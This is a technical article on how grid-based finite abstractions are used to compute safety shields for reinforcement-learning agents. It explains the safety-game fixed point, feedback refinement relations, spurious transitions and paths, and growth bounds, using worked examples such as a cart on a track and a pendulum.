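# Grid resolution and spurious transitions in finite abstractions for safety shields

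## How a shield is computed on a grid, and why it is sound

A shield restricts a learning agent to actions after which it can still stay safe forever. The agent learns by reinforcement: it tries actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and over many episodes settles on a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earn a high reward. Subtracting reward for accidents makes them rarer but does not rule them out. A shield prevents them, provided that its model of the environment is right. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) dates the first shielded learning agents to 2018 and describes the two things needed to build a shield: a model of the environment and a specification that separates permitted from forbidden behaviour. The agent's reward is not used. Engineers can install the shield before or after training, and this choice affects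 what the agent learns.

Most of the difficulty is in guaranteeing safety for ever. A car at full speed one metre from a wall has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash, so checking for collisions one step ahead is too late. To find all such states, we treat the uncertain part of the environment as an opponent and solve a safety game. The agent picks an action, the opponent picks any outcome that the model permits, and the agent wins if the play never enters an unsafe state. Koenighofer and colleagues describe the standard solution, which works backwards from the set of unsafe states. It repeatedly adds every state where, whatever action the agent picks, the opponent can pick an outcome already in the set, and it stops when the set no longer grows. The remaining states form the winning region. On a finite graph, this takes time linear in the size of the graph.

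The state of a cart, a drone or a power converter is a tuple of real numbers, so a procedure that visits states one at a time would never finish. The usual remedy is a finite abstraction, a transition system whose states are cells (boxes) of the continuous state space and whose transitions cover everything the real system can do. Even then, it may be impractical or impossible to determine exactly whether some state in one cell can reach another cell in one step. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, express this question for a bouncing ball as a formula over the real numbers. Deciding that formula may take doubly exponential time, and the problem becomes undecidable for nonlinear dynamics with trigonometric functions. In practice, therefore, the transitions are approximate, and the shield's soundness depends on whether the approximation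 adds transitions or misses them.

### From a cart to a shield, step by step

Consider a cart on a straight track between two walls. Its position p lies in [0, 10) m and its velocity v in [−2, 2) m/s. At the start of each sampling period τ a controller picks an acceleration a of −1, 0 or 1 m/s² and holds it, so that one period later

$$p' = p + v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2, \qquad v' = v + a\tau.$$

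The cart is safe as long as both numbers stay in their ranges. (This makes speeding a failure on a par with hitting a wall, which is a simplification, but it keeps the example small.)

The first step is to divide the states into a grid of cells. The grid spacing η lists a cell's side length in each dimension. With η = (1 m, 1 m/s), the cart has 10 × 4 = 40 cells. Each cell is half-open, meaning it contains its lower edges but not its upper ones, so every state belongs to exactly one cell. If the cells were closed, a cart at exactly 3 m would be in two cells, or four if its velocity also fell on a grid line, and the construction would have to account for all of them.

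The cart has three inputs, which gives 120 pairs of a cell and an input. A system with a continuous range of actions needs a finite list of actions instead.

For each pair (c, u), one then computes the successor set F(c, u), which contains every cell reachable in the abstraction from cell c under input u in one sampling period. Take τ = 1 s and the cell with p in [7, 8) and v in [0, 1). If the cart coasts, its position ends up in [7, 9) and its velocity is unchanged, so there are two successor cells. If it accelerates, its position ends up in [7.5, 9.5) and its velocity in [1, 2), so there are three. This can be done by hand for the cart but not for most systems, so tools enclose the reachable states in a box, for example by using a growth bound, a function that limits how far two nearby trajectories can drift apart in one period.

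A cell counts as safe only if every state in it is safe, so a cell that an obstacle overlaps even slightly is unsafe. Here, all 40 cells lie wholly inside the safe set. Everything beyond the edge of the grid counts as unsafe.

The last step is to delete every safe cell that has no input keeping all its successors inside the safe set, and to repeat this on the smaller set until a round deletes nothing. On the cart, the first round deletes the cell with p in [9, 10) and v in [0, 1), since even full braking spreads it over [8.5, 10.5) m. It also deletes the two cells nearest the right-hand wall with v in [1, 2), and the mirror images of all three at the left-hand wall, for a total of six. The second round deletes the cell with p in [7, 8) and v in [1, 2), along with its mirror image, because coasting leads only to deleted cells and braking may lead to the cell at [9, 10) deleted in the first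 round. The third round deletes nothing, leaving 32 cells.

As a formula, let S be the set of safe cells and U(c) the inputs available in cell c, and define

$$\mathrm{Pre}(Y) = \{\,c : \text{there is } u \in U(c) \text{ with } F(c,u) \subseteq Y\,\}.$$

The deletion procedure starts from $W_0 = S$ and computes $W_{k+1} = S \cap \mathrm{Pre}(W_k)$. Every round but the last removes at least one cell, so it stops. The result W is the largest set of cells that satisfies

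$$W = S \cap \mathrm{Pre}(W),$$

in other words the greatest fixed point of the map from Y to S ∩ Pre(Y). This W is the winning region of the abstract game, and the shield works only there. Roy, Tabuada and Majumdar (2010), in *Safety-Guarantee Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the same iteration, and it has not gone out of use: *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) presents it as the classical approach.

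The shield itself is then a lookup table. In a cell c of W it allows

$$\sigma(c) = \{\,u \in U(c) : F(c,u) \subseteq W\,\}.$$

For the cart the table comes out as follows.

| Velocity (m/s) | Winning region (m) | Allows a = +1 | Allows a = 0 | Allows a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2) | [0, 7) | nowhere | [0, 5) | [0, 7) |
| [0, 1) | [0, 9) | [0, 5) | [0, 8) | [2, 9) |
| [−1, 0) | [1, 10) | [1, 8) | [2, 10) | [5, 10) |
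| [−2, −1) | [3, 10) | [3, 10) | [5, 10) | nowhere |

This is the most permissive shield, meaning that any strategy that wins the abstract game uses only inputs that σ lists for the current cell. Roy and colleagues note that a safety game always has such a maximal strategy and that it needs no memory, so the shield needs only the current cell. However, the shield is most permissive only with respect to the abstraction. For example, the table does not allow a cart standing still at 5 m to accelerate, even though the cart could accelerate for one second, brake for the next, and come to rest at 6 m with 4 m to spare.

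The role of U(c) in these formulas is easy to get wrong in code. Some tools store an empty successor set for an input that may leave the grid. The empty set is a subset of every set, so a program that tests only whether F(c, u) ⊆ W will accept these inputs when it should reject them. Rungger and Zamani's *SCOTS* stores empty sets in this way and therefore restricts Pre to inputs with at least one successor.

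The other is what happens outside W, where the SCOTS controller allows every input. This is harmless in a proof that only covers states starting in W, but it is a bad default for a machine that a gust or a sensor fault may push out of W. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend defining a fallback for those states, such as braking or landing.

### Why a strategy for cells keeps states safe

The game knows nothing of individual states, so something has to connect the two levels. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, introduced the connection that fits a shield best. Write f(x, u) for the set of states that the real system can reach from state x under input u in one period; it is a set rather than a point because of disturbances. Relate each state to the cell, or cells, that contain it. This relation is a feedback refinement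 relation if two conditions hold for every state x and every cell c containing x:

1. Every input available in c is also available to the real system in x.
2. For every input u available in c, every cell that contains a state of f(x, u) belongs to F(c, u).

Suppose the real system starts in a state x whose cell c is in W, and the agent chooses any input u from σ(c). By condition 1, the real system can apply u. By condition 2, the next state lies in a cell of F(c, u), whatever the disturbance. Since u is in σ(c) only if F(c, u) lies inside W, the next state is also in a cell of W. The same argument applies at every step, and W contains only safe cells, so the system is safe at every sampling instant.

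Reissig and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the controller may pursue any goal that can be stated about a sequence of states. They show that the abstraction can do anything the real system does under the controller. They also prove a converse, that the two conditions must hold if every controller for the abstraction is to carry over in this way using only a lookup of the current cell.

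Older work relied on alternating simulation, which is a weaker condition. For each input in the abstraction, it requires only that some input of the real system has a matching effect, and the matching input may depend on the exact state. Reissig and colleagues show how this fails with a three-state example. Two real states share one abstract state, and the abstraction has an input 0 that leads out of it. Input 0 leads out of one of the real states, but leaving the other requires input 1. A controller that receives only the abstract state cannot determine which input to apply. This matters in practice for a shield because it passes the agent's own action through and should not have to translate it.

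Condition 2 requires F(c, u) to include every real successor but allows extra ones. Suppose two abstractions of the same system have the same cells and inputs, but the second has larger successor sets. Any input that keeps the larger set inside Y also keeps the smaller one inside Y, so Pre(Y) for the second abstraction is contained in Pre(Y) for the first. The same holds at every round of deletion, so the second winning region is contained in the first. Both lie inside the true safe region, the set of states from which the real system can be kept safe for ever. Spurious transitions, those that no state in the cell can make, can therefore shrink the winning region but cannot extend it beyond the true safe region.

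The cart example shows that a grid can exclude safe states even when the successor sets are exact. From 9.2 m and 0.1 m/s, one second of full braking takes the cart to 8.8 m and −0.9 m/s, well inside the winning region. The starting state is still excluded, because the shield classifies each cell as a whole and this cell also contains 9.9 m and 0.9 m/s, from which the same braking takes the cart to 10.3 m.

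That loss is understandable, because the cell contains doomed states. But the deletion procedure also removed the cell with p in [7, 8) and v in [1, 2), even though full braking from any state in it stops the cart in less than 2 m, short of the wall.

Omitting a real successor is worse than adding a spurious one, because an unsafe input may then look safe. The deletion then stops too early, and W may include states from which safety can no longer be guaranteed. Brorholt and colleagues encountered this problem when they computed successors for the bouncing ball by simulating a few sample points from each cell. On one of their grids, with two sample points per dimension, a test with random actions found an unsafe run under the finished shield.

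*A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) lists missing transitions among four errors that inexperienced model-builders typically make. The guide covers systems whose controller is already fixed, but the list also applies to shields. The other three errors concern coverage, pruning and the specification. Cells may fail to cover the whole state space, leaving some states without a table entry. A builder may prune transitions that look like artefacts without a certificate that no real state makes them. The specification may also change meaning when it is translated to the grid, for example if a half-safe cell is treated as safe. All four errors break the induction above, and none causes an error message. They tend to make the shield look better, with a larger winning region and fewer blocked actions.

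The guarantee has two limits unrelated to the grid. First, it covers only the sampling instants, so a separate check is needed to show that the system stays safe between them. The cart on this grid does stay safe, because whenever an allowed input reverses its direction, the cart starts at least 1 m from the wall it is moving towards and needs less than 1 m to turn round. Second, the proof applies only to the model. If f leaves out a disturbance that the real machine meets, condition 2 is proved for the model but not for the machine.

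### Four tools and their abstractions

The deletion procedure has hardly changed since 2010. Tools differ in the abstraction they apply it to, and so in the systems they can handle and the guarantee they give.

*PESSOA* (Mazo, Davitian and Tabuada, 2010) presented a toolbox that turns a differential equation into a finite model and synthesizes a controller from it. The underlying theory allows a small mismatch between the model and the real system. *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* (2007) showed that the two can match in both directions to within any chosen precision ε if the system is incrementally stable, meaning that trajectories under the same input converge wherever they start. *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions* (2010) dropped that requirement but guarantees a match in only one direction. Pessoa supports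 both kinds of model.

In either case the guarantee holds only up to ε. A controller that keeps the model off the wall guarantees only that the real cart stays within ε of the model, so one has to shrink the safe set by ε beforehand. A smaller ε means a larger model. CPS-VO's *Pessoa*, an entry in a research community's tool catalogue, lists the project as no longer active.

*CoSyMA* (Mouelhi, Girard and Gössler, 2012; conference version 2013) handles only incrementally stable systems that switch between a finite number of modes. This restriction allows a very simple abstraction. Its states are lattice points rather than boxes, and each has exactly one successor per input, the lattice point nearest to where the trajectory ends. Stability keeps the rounding error bounded, so there is no need to enlarge a set of successors to account for it. The tool can also combine coarse and fine lattices,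 using the fine ones only where the coarse one fails.

The cart does not qualify for CoSyMA because two carts that start with different velocities and receive the same accelerations keep the same difference in velocity, so they drift apart for as long as they run.

SCOTS, from 2016, can handle the cart. Rungger and Zamani build its abstraction on feedback refinement relations, use a growth bound to over-approximate successor sets, and allow for bounded disturbances and measurement errors. They stress that the resulting controller, unlike one from alternating simulation, needs to know only which cell the system is in and does not have to store the abstraction. The second advantage matters because, as Reissig and colleagues point out, an abstraction may have millions of states and billions of transitions. Like its two predecessors, SCOTS can store sets and transitions as binary decision diagrams,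 a compressed representation of Boolean functions that saves memory but slows the construction.

Peper and colleagues still count SCOTS among the state-of-the-art tools in 2026. The relation behind SCOTS also appears in *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which synthesizes controllers from requirements in ordinary language and names the relation as a way to transfer a controller from the abstraction to the real system.

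Uppaal Coshy is the only one of the four made for shields. It is integrated into the model checker Uppaal, so a user can compute a shield and train an agent under it in one environment (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025, *UPPAAL COSHY*). It uses half-open cells and the same fixed point as above, and accepts far richer models than the other three, including models with random jumps and calls to external C code.

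For such models no general method computes exact successors, so the tool simulates from a regular pattern of points in each cell and records the cells where the runs end. This can miss successors but does not add any. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield for the cells is a shield for the states, but the theorem is about the exact transition system, and the one the tool computes may have fewer transitions. They therefore test the finished shield by statistical model checking, which estimates the probability of a violation from many simulated runs.

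## How a grid adds unsafe behaviour that the system does not have

The coarse cart grid lost the cell with p in [7, 8) and v in [1, 2), even though full braking always works from there and the successor sets on that grid are exact. It lost the cell because it chains two transitions that no single cart can make in succession. One second of braking can take a cart from this cell to the cell with p in [9, 10) and v in [0, 1). For instance, a cart at 7.9 m and 1.9 m/s arrives at 9.3 m and 0.9 m/s. A cart elsewhere in the new cell, at 9.9 m and 0.9 m/s, ends beyond the wall after one more second of braking. But two seconds of braking take a cart from p to p + 2v − 2, which stays below 10 m whenever p is below 8 m and v is below 2 m/s.

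A safe cell can look unsafe for two reasons. The computed successor set may be larger than the true one, or the abstraction may join real transitions into a path that no cart follows, even when every successor set is correct. Better reachability analysis only helps with the oversized successor sets.

### Spurious transitions and spurious paths

Let f(c, u) be the set of states that the system can reach in one sampling period from any state in cell c under input u. In the definition of Peper and colleagues, a transition from c to c′ is spurious if no state in c makes it:

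$$f(c,u) \cap c' = \varnothing.$$

Such transitions come from the way a tool encloses f(c, u). If it draws a box around the true image and lists every cell the box touches, it also lists cells near the corners of the box, which a sheared or bent image may not reach.

For a path of cells c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, the same guide gives a test that keeps track of which states could have followed the path so far:

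$$R_0 = c_0, \qquad R_k = c_k \cap f(R_{k-1}, u_{k-1}).$$

If some R_k is empty, no trajectory follows the path, so the path is spurious. (The input u in both formulas is an addition for shields.) The transition test applies f to the whole cell, while the path test applies it only to the part that a trajectory on this path could occupy. The safety game works with whole cells at every step, so it does not track where in the cell the state was.

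Peper and colleagues describe spurious trajectories as the result of compounding spurious transitions. This can make R_k empty, but the cart shows that R_k can also become empty when every transition is real. In *An Abstraction Refinement Approach Combining Precise and Approximated Techniques*, which concerns software, Sharygina, Tonetta and Tsitovich distinguish spurious transitions from spurious paths. They call an abstraction precise if every abstract transition corresponds to some transition of the real program. A precise abstraction therefore has no spurious transitions, but it can still have spurious paths because it merges states.

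Merging states also explains why a cart with exactly one next state for each input can have two or three successor cells. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (2025) states that the abstraction of a deterministic system is usually nondeterministic and has lost information about the system. *Computing abstractions of nonlinear systems* (2009) describes two successive losses. The first comes from dividing the state space into cells, after which, in general, no fixed number of past cells is enough to decide which sequences of cells are possible. The second comes from approximating the reachable sets.

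Better reachability analysis can shrink F(c, u) only to the exact successor set, because the soundness conditions of Reissig and colleagues require F(c, u) to contain every cell that meets f(c, u). Removing a real transition to break up a spurious path would also remove it for the states that do make it.

Above that floor, computing tighter reachable sets reduces the number of spurious transitions. *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation* (2015) computed reachable sets from the local dynamics and got fewer spurious transitions than methods based on Lyapunov functions, and so had a better chance of finding a controller. Peper and colleagues measured the effect on a single grid of 60³ cells, for a unicycle that has to steer round an obstacle to a goal. With bounding boxes, a cell had 9.62 successors on average, and model checking verified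 21.7% of the truly safe cells. With successors found by sampling, which are never spurious, the average fell to 6.68 and the share verified rose to 27.1%. Removing the spurious transitions therefore still left most of the truly safe cells unverified, partly because the unicycle has to reach a goal and the abstraction allows it to stay in one cell for ever.

Spurious transitions and spurious paths need different repairs. Tightening the transition relation removes a spurious transition, but removing a spurious path requires finer states, for example by splitting cells along the path. *Refining Approximations in Software Predicate Abstraction* (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004) describes what happens when a model checker, Slam, applies only the second repair. Slam had to prove that a program never reaches an error that requires x < y and y < z but not x < z. It already tracked all three comparisons,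 but it updated each one independently and so allowed the impossible combination. Adding more comparisons could not help, and Slam got stuck on the same false alarm in every round.

Repairing spurious transitions piecemeal can be slow. On a small program from Sharygina and colleagues, a method that did this took 42 rounds and 5.8 seconds. Computing the precise abstraction from the start took 2 rounds and 3.6 seconds, nearly all of it spent on the abstraction. Their combined method, which computes precise transitions only where a spurious one has appeared, took 4 rounds and under half a second.

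### Ten braking steps, ten roundings

In the cart example, we can measure the loss from spurious paths separately. With τ = 0.1 s and velocity cells 0.1 m/s wide, one period of full braking lowers the velocity by exactly one cell width, so each velocity cell maps exactly onto the one below it. The position changes by 0.1v − 0.005 metres. A cart that starts just under 1 m/s covers just under 9.5 cm in the first period, 8.5 cm in the second, and so on down to 0.5 cm in the tenth. The total is 50 cm, which matches the braking distance v²/2a.

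The successor sets are exact, so no transition is spurious. A bounding box would give the same sets, because under braking the image of a cell fills a single velocity row and touches every position cell between its rear and its front.

After the first period, the true front has moved 9.5 cm and lies somewhere inside a position cell. The abstraction records only which cell, so the second step has to allow for a cart at the front edge of the foremost cell it may occupy. In effect, each step rounds the distance up to a whole number of cells. All distances in the table are in centimetres.

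| Velocity cell (m/s) | True advance | 10 cm cells | 5 cm cells | 2 cm cells | 1 cm cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.9, 1.0) | 9.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| [0.8, 0.9) | 8.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| [0.7, 0.8) | 7.5 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| [0.6, 0.7) | 6.5 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| [0.5, 0.6) | 5.5 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| [0.4, 0.5) | 4.5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| [0.3, 0.4) | 3.5 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| [0.2, 0.3) | 2.5 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
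| [0.1, 0.2) | 1.5 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| [0, 0.1) | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| **Braking distance** | **50** | **100** | **75** | **60** | **55** |

If h is the width of a position cell and d₁ to d₁₀ are the true advances, the abstract braking distance is

$$D(h) = h \sum_{i=1}^{10} \left\lceil \frac{d_i}{h} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For the four widths in the table this comes to 0.50 m + 5h. The rounding adds half a cell per step on average, and there are ten steps. From just under 2 m/s the cart needs twenty steps, so the excess doubles to 10h: with 10 cm cells the abstraction requires 3 m of free track where the cart needs 2 m.

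Rounding up adds half a cell per step on average, but some cell widths happen to add less. With 5 mm cells, every advance in the table is a whole number of cells, so nothing rounds up and the abstract braking distance is exactly 50 cm. With 4 mm cells, it goes back up to 52 cm.

The path test shows where the abstraction's behaviour diverges from the cart's. With 10 cm cells, one path starts in the cell with p in [8.0, 8.1) and v in [0.9, 1.0) and moves one position cell forward in every braking step. The set R_k is non-empty for the first four steps, so a real cart can follow the path that far. At the fifth step the path enters the position cell [8.5, 8.6), but even a cart that starts at the front of its cell with the highest speed has only reached about 8.47 m, so R₅ is empty. The game still continues along the path to [9.0, 9.1).

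One remedy is to round less often. *Correct-by-construction control synthesis for buck converters with event-triggered state measurement* (2019) attributes spurious behaviour in one-step abstractions to nondeterminism that accumulates from step to step. One mode of that converter lasts a fixed time, so the abstraction covers it with a single long transition. The cart could do the same with one second of braking. From the cell in question, this braking moves the front by 50 cm, which is exactly five 10 cm cells, so the entire excess disappears. However, a shield built this way commits the cart to braking for the full second.

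Another remedy is to remember more than the current cell. In *Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems*, Banse, Romao and colleagues (2022) call sequences that exist only in the abstraction "spurious words" and give an example in which lengthening the memory from 1 to 2 removes all of them. *Memory-dependent abstractions of stochastic systems through the lens of transfer operators* (2025) compares memory with resolution, using two models with 531,441 transition probabilities each. The model with a coarser partition and more memory approximated the system better than the one with a finer partition and less memory. That result is about the accuracy of probability distributions, and it may not carry over to the size of a winning region. A shield with memory also can't look up its allowed actions from the current cell alone.

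### How one lost cell spreads

When the deletion procedure removes a cell, each of its predecessors loses an input. Most predecessors have other inputs and remain, but the agent has fewer choices there. The procedure removes the rest in the next round, and their predecessors lose inputs in turn.

With 10 cm cells on the 10 m track, ten velocity rows cover carts that move towards the right-hand wall at less than 1 m/s. The first round removes the last position cell in all ten rows, the second removes the next position cell in the nine rows above the slowest, and so on. After ten rounds the procedure has removed 55 cells. Only 25 of them contain a state from which the cart must hit the wall, and the procedure removes the other 30 solely because of spurious paths.

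The grid also rules out safe actions in cells that remain in the winning region. In the row with v in [0.9, 1.0), the shield allows braking only if the front of the cell is at least 1.0 m from the wall, although the real cart needs 0.50 m. It requires 1.1 m for coasting, where the cart needs 0.60 m, and 1.4 m for accelerating, where the cart needs 0.71 m. The gap is largest for accelerating because the added speed requires another braking step, which is also rounded up. A learning agent under this shield would have safe actions blocked well before it reached any cell outside the winning region.

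On a long track, the grid wrongly marks states as unsafe only near the walls, but if these two zones meet in the middle, the winning region is empty. With position cells of 10 cm, the winning region has twelve cells on a 0.4 m track and none on a 0.3 m track. On the shorter track, the first round removes the right-hand cell for every cart that may be moving right, and the left-hand cell for every cart moving left. The second round removes the middle cell at every speed, because under any input the cart may cross into one of the cells just removed. The third round removes the rest. Yet a real cart standing still in the middle of this track is safe, and halving the position cells to 5 cm makes the winning region non-empty again.

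In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) give a starker case. A point with no inputs to choose from circles a disc-shaped obstacle centred on the origin. The point's distance from the origin never changes, so every state outside the obstacle is safe. They divide the square from −2 to 2 in each dimension into sixteen cells of side 1, sample every 1.2 time units, and define the transitions by exact images. The deletion procedure then removes every cell.

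Two rounds remove all the remaining cells if the disc is small enough to make only the four central cells unsafe. Each of the eight cells along the sides contains a state that rotates into a central cell, so the first round removes all eight. The second round removes the four corner cells, because each has a real transition into a side cell. But every state in a corner cell is at least 1.41 from the origin, and no trajectory from there is ever in a central cell at a sampling instant. The corner cells are therefore removed because of a spurious path from corner to side to centre.

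### Telling the two losses apart

Refining the grid to see whether the winning region grows is a poor test, because smaller cells reduce the rounding but usually also come with tighter successor sets, and either could cause the growth. A better test is to keep the cells, the inputs, the sampling period and the set of safe cells fixed, recompute the successor sets more tightly, and solve the game again. Any cells this adds to the winning region had been lost to spurious transitions.

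In a 2023 example, Brorholt and colleagues used JuliaReach, a reachability tool that advances in small time steps, to compute over-approximated successor sets for a bouncing ball. With a grid spacing of 0.01 and a time step of 0.002, the solution to the game excluded the ball's starting state. Reducing the time step to 0.001 on the same grid produced a shield, so spurious transitions had caused the failure. The change increased the computation time from 24.5 hours to 41 hours.

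For many systems nobody can compute exact successor sets, but one can bracket them between a sampled set and an over-approximation. Since extra transitions can only shrink the winning region,

$$W_{\text{over}} \subseteq W_{\text{exact}} \subseteq W_{\text{sampled}}.$$

If a cell is missing even from W_sampled, better reachability analysis cannot recover it on that grid. Brorholt and colleagues found an example in a DC-DC converter, a circuit that has to hold its output voltage within half a volt of 15 V. At a grid spacing of 0.05, the starting state was losing with three sample points per dimension and again with four. All the transitions were real, so the grid was too coarse, and a spacing of 0.02 produced a shield. With only two sample points per dimension, the coarser grid had seemed to work. The sparse sampling must have missed a transition that makes the starting state losing, which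 is a reason to trust a losing result from sampled successors more than a winning one.

A cell that lies in W_sampled but not in W_over may or may not be safe, and denser sampling reduces the difference between the two sets. At a grid spacing of 0.02, JuliaReach could not prove that any safe strategy exists for the bouncing ball. On the same grid, sampling with 4, 8 and 16 points per dimension produced a shield each time, and random tests found no unsafe run under any of these shields. Brorholt and colleagues suggest that the over-approximation was too conservative. The consistent results under denser sampling support this explanation but do not prove it.

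We can check a single cell without solving the whole game again. We choose an input sequence that ought to be safe, such as full braking, follow an abstract path from the cell to a lost one, and compute R_k until it becomes empty. We then check that last transition alone, starting from the whole of the previous cell. If the image of the whole cell does not intersect the next cell either, the transition is spurious and a tighter successor set will remove it. On the 10 cm cart grid, R_k becomes empty at the fifth step, between the position cells [8.4, 8.5) and [8.5, 8.6). No reachability tool, however accurate, will remove this transition, because a cart at 8.48 m and 0.55 m/s makes it, reaching 8.53 m.

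## Computing successor sets with a growth bound

The cart's successor sets were exact, but for most systems a tool can only enclose the reachable states. SCOTS runs one simulation for each cell and input, then uses a growth bound to estimate how far the other states in the cell can stray from the simulated one. If the user derives the bound correctly, the method never misses a successor, but for some systems most of the successors it lists are spurious.

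### From one simulation to a list of cells

Let a cell have midpoint m and radius r, where r lists half of each side length (r = η/2). Rungger and Zamani compute its successor set under an input u in four steps:

1. Evaluate the growth bound β to get a new radius r′ = β(r, u).
2. Simulate the midpoint for one sampling period τ, holding u constant, and call the end point m′.
3. Collect every cell that the box from m′ − r′ to m′ + r′ touches, including cells outside the grid.
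4. If all of these cells lie on the grid, store them as the successor set. Otherwise store the empty set, which makes u unavailable in this cell.

To define the growth bound, write φ(τ, p, u) for the state that the undisturbed system reaches from p in time τ. Reissig and colleagues call β a growth bound if it never decreases when r increases, and if every trajectory ξ under input u, disturbed or not, satisfies

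$$|\xi(\tau) - \varphi(\tau,p,u)| \le \beta(|\xi(0) - p|,\,u)$$

for every starting point p in the region of interest. The absolute values and the inequality apply to each dimension separately.

Every state in the cell is within r of the midpoint m. By the growth bound with p = m, the trajectory from each state ends within β(r, u) of m′ and so lies inside the box at that time. Step 3 therefore collects every cell that the system can reach.

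### Building the bound from the Jacobian

Suppose the system obeys x′ = f(x, u), plus a disturbance of at most w in each dimension. The Jacobian of f is the matrix of its partial derivatives: entry (i, j) measures how strongly the rate of change of variable i reacts to a small change in variable j. Reissig and colleagues choose a matrix L(u) with

$$L_{ij}(u) \ge \begin{cases} \partial f_i/\partial x_i & \text{if } i = j,\\ |\partial f_i/\partial x_j| & \text{if } i \ne j, \end{cases}$$

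at every state that a trajectory may visit during the period. They prove that the following function then meets the definition:

$$\beta(r,u) = \exp(\tau L(u))\, r + \left(\int_0^{\tau} \exp(s L(u))\, ds\right) w.$$

The first term comes from the size of the cell. The second comes from the disturbance and does not depend on cell size. β(r, u) is the solution at time τ of ρ′ = Lρ + w with ρ(0) = r, so the code does not need a matrix exponential. SCOTS integrates this equation with the same kind of solver that it uses for the midpoint.

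The diagonal entries keep their sign because a negative entry shrinks the gap between two trajectories in that dimension. For example, if a faster aircraft has more drag than a slower one, their speeds converge, and the bound can account for this. For off-diagonal entries, only the absolute value is safe to use, because the radius gives the distance between two trajectories in dimension j but not which has the larger value. The gap in j could therefore widen or narrow the gap in i.

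For the cart, L has a single non-zero entry, the 1 that links velocity to position. The formula gives a position radius of r_p + τr_v and leaves the velocity radius at r_v. With cells of 1 m by 1 m/s and τ = 1 s, the cell with p in [7, 8) and v in [0, 1) gets a new position radius of 1 m and keeps its velocity radius of 0.5 m/s. If the cart coasts, the midpoint moves to 8 m at 0.5 m/s, so the box runs from 7 to 9 m and from 0 to 1 m/s. The exact image is a parallelogram, because the faster states in the cell travel further. The box is the smallest axis-aligned box containing it, and if the cells are half-open, the box and the parallelogram touch the same two cells.

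Reissig and colleagues use closed cells and a closed box, so a box that ends exactly on a grid line also touches the cells beyond it. With closed cells, the coasting cart has 12 successors instead of 2, and some of them have a velocity that the cart cannot have. A builder who uses half-open cells can avoid this by tracking which sides of the image are open, or by choosing a different spacing that moves the simulated end points off the grid lines.

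### Why no trajectory can outrun the bound

The proof compares the undisturbed trajectory from the cell's midpoint with a disturbed trajectory from elsewhere in the cell. Let ρ(t) be the solution of ρ′ = Lρ + w with ρ(0) = r. At time zero, the gap between the trajectories in each dimension i is at most ρ_i. Suppose that dimension i is later the first in which the gap reaches ρ_i. At that moment, the gap in every other dimension j is still at most ρ_j.

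By the mean value theorem, the difference between the two values of f_i equals the sum of the gaps, each multiplied by a partial derivative of f_i at some point on the straight line between the two states. The gap in dimension i therefore grows no faster than

$$\sum_j L_{ij}\,\rho_j + w_i,$$

which is also the growth rate of ρ_i. Equal rates do not quite rule out overtaking, so Reissig and colleagues first add a small ε to the growth of ρ. Now ρ_i grows strictly faster than the gap, which cannot pass it. Letting ε shrink to zero gives the result.

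The disturbance w enters only once because the midpoint's trajectory has none. The theorem requires the inequalities for L to hold on a convex set that contains the trajectories for the whole period, because the proof takes derivatives along straight lines between states that the trajectories reach during it. Such a set is called an a priori enclosure because the user needs it before computing the bound.

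The growth bound can be wrong if the Jacobian is checked only inside the starting cell. Take the one-dimensional system x′ = x², with cells of width 0.2, τ = 1 and the starting cell [0.4, 0.6). The derivative 2x is at most 1.2 in this cell, and with L = 1.2 the radius grows from 0.1 to 0.33. The midpoint moves from 0.5 to 1, so the box ends at 1.33. But a state at 0.59 moves to 1.44, which is in the cell [1.4, 1.6), and the computed successor set does not include that cell. An enclosure of the trajectories has to reach 1.5, where the derivative is 3, so the bound requires L = 3. The radius is then 2.0, which is safe but far too large, so a shorter sampling period or smaller cells would be advisable.

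The effect also appears in realistic models. *SCOTS (0.2)*, the tool's user manual (Rungger, 2017), works through an airliner's landing with τ = 0.25 s. On the grid, the flight path angle lies between −3° and 0°. An interval-arithmetic solver, which encloses all trajectories at once, returned an enclosure spanning −4.29° to 1.22°. The sensitivity of the climb rate to speed is the sine of this angle, so the corresponding entry of L is 0.075, rather than the 0.052 that the grid alone would give.

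### The hanging pendulum

Let θ be the angle of an undamped pendulum from its hanging position and ω its angular velocity, and choose the units so that small swings have a frequency of 1 rad/s. Near the hanging position, θ′ = ω and ω′ = −θ. The Jacobian A and the matrix L are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With a cell radius of 0.05 in both dimensions and τ = 1, the growth bound gives a radius of

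$$0.05\,(\cosh 1 + \sinh 1) = 0.05\,e \approx 0.136.$$

The true motion rotates the cell in the (θ, ω) plane by 1 radian without changing its size. The smallest upright box around the rotated square has a radius of 0.05(cos 1 + sin 1) ≈ 0.069, about half the radius given by the growth bound.

A box of width b, placed at random on a grid of spacing h, touches 1 + b/h cells per dimension on average, so a radius can be converted into an average number of successors. With a spacing of 0.1, the growth bound gives (1 + 2.72)² ≈ 13.8 successors, and the exact box gives (1 + 1.38)² ≈ 5.7. The rotated square itself touches 4.8 cells on average.

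For example, the midpoint of the cell with both θ and ω in [0.1, 0.2) moves to θ = 0.207 and ω = −0.045. The growth bound's box covers four columns and three rows, so the abstraction lists 12 successors, of which the pendulum can reach six.

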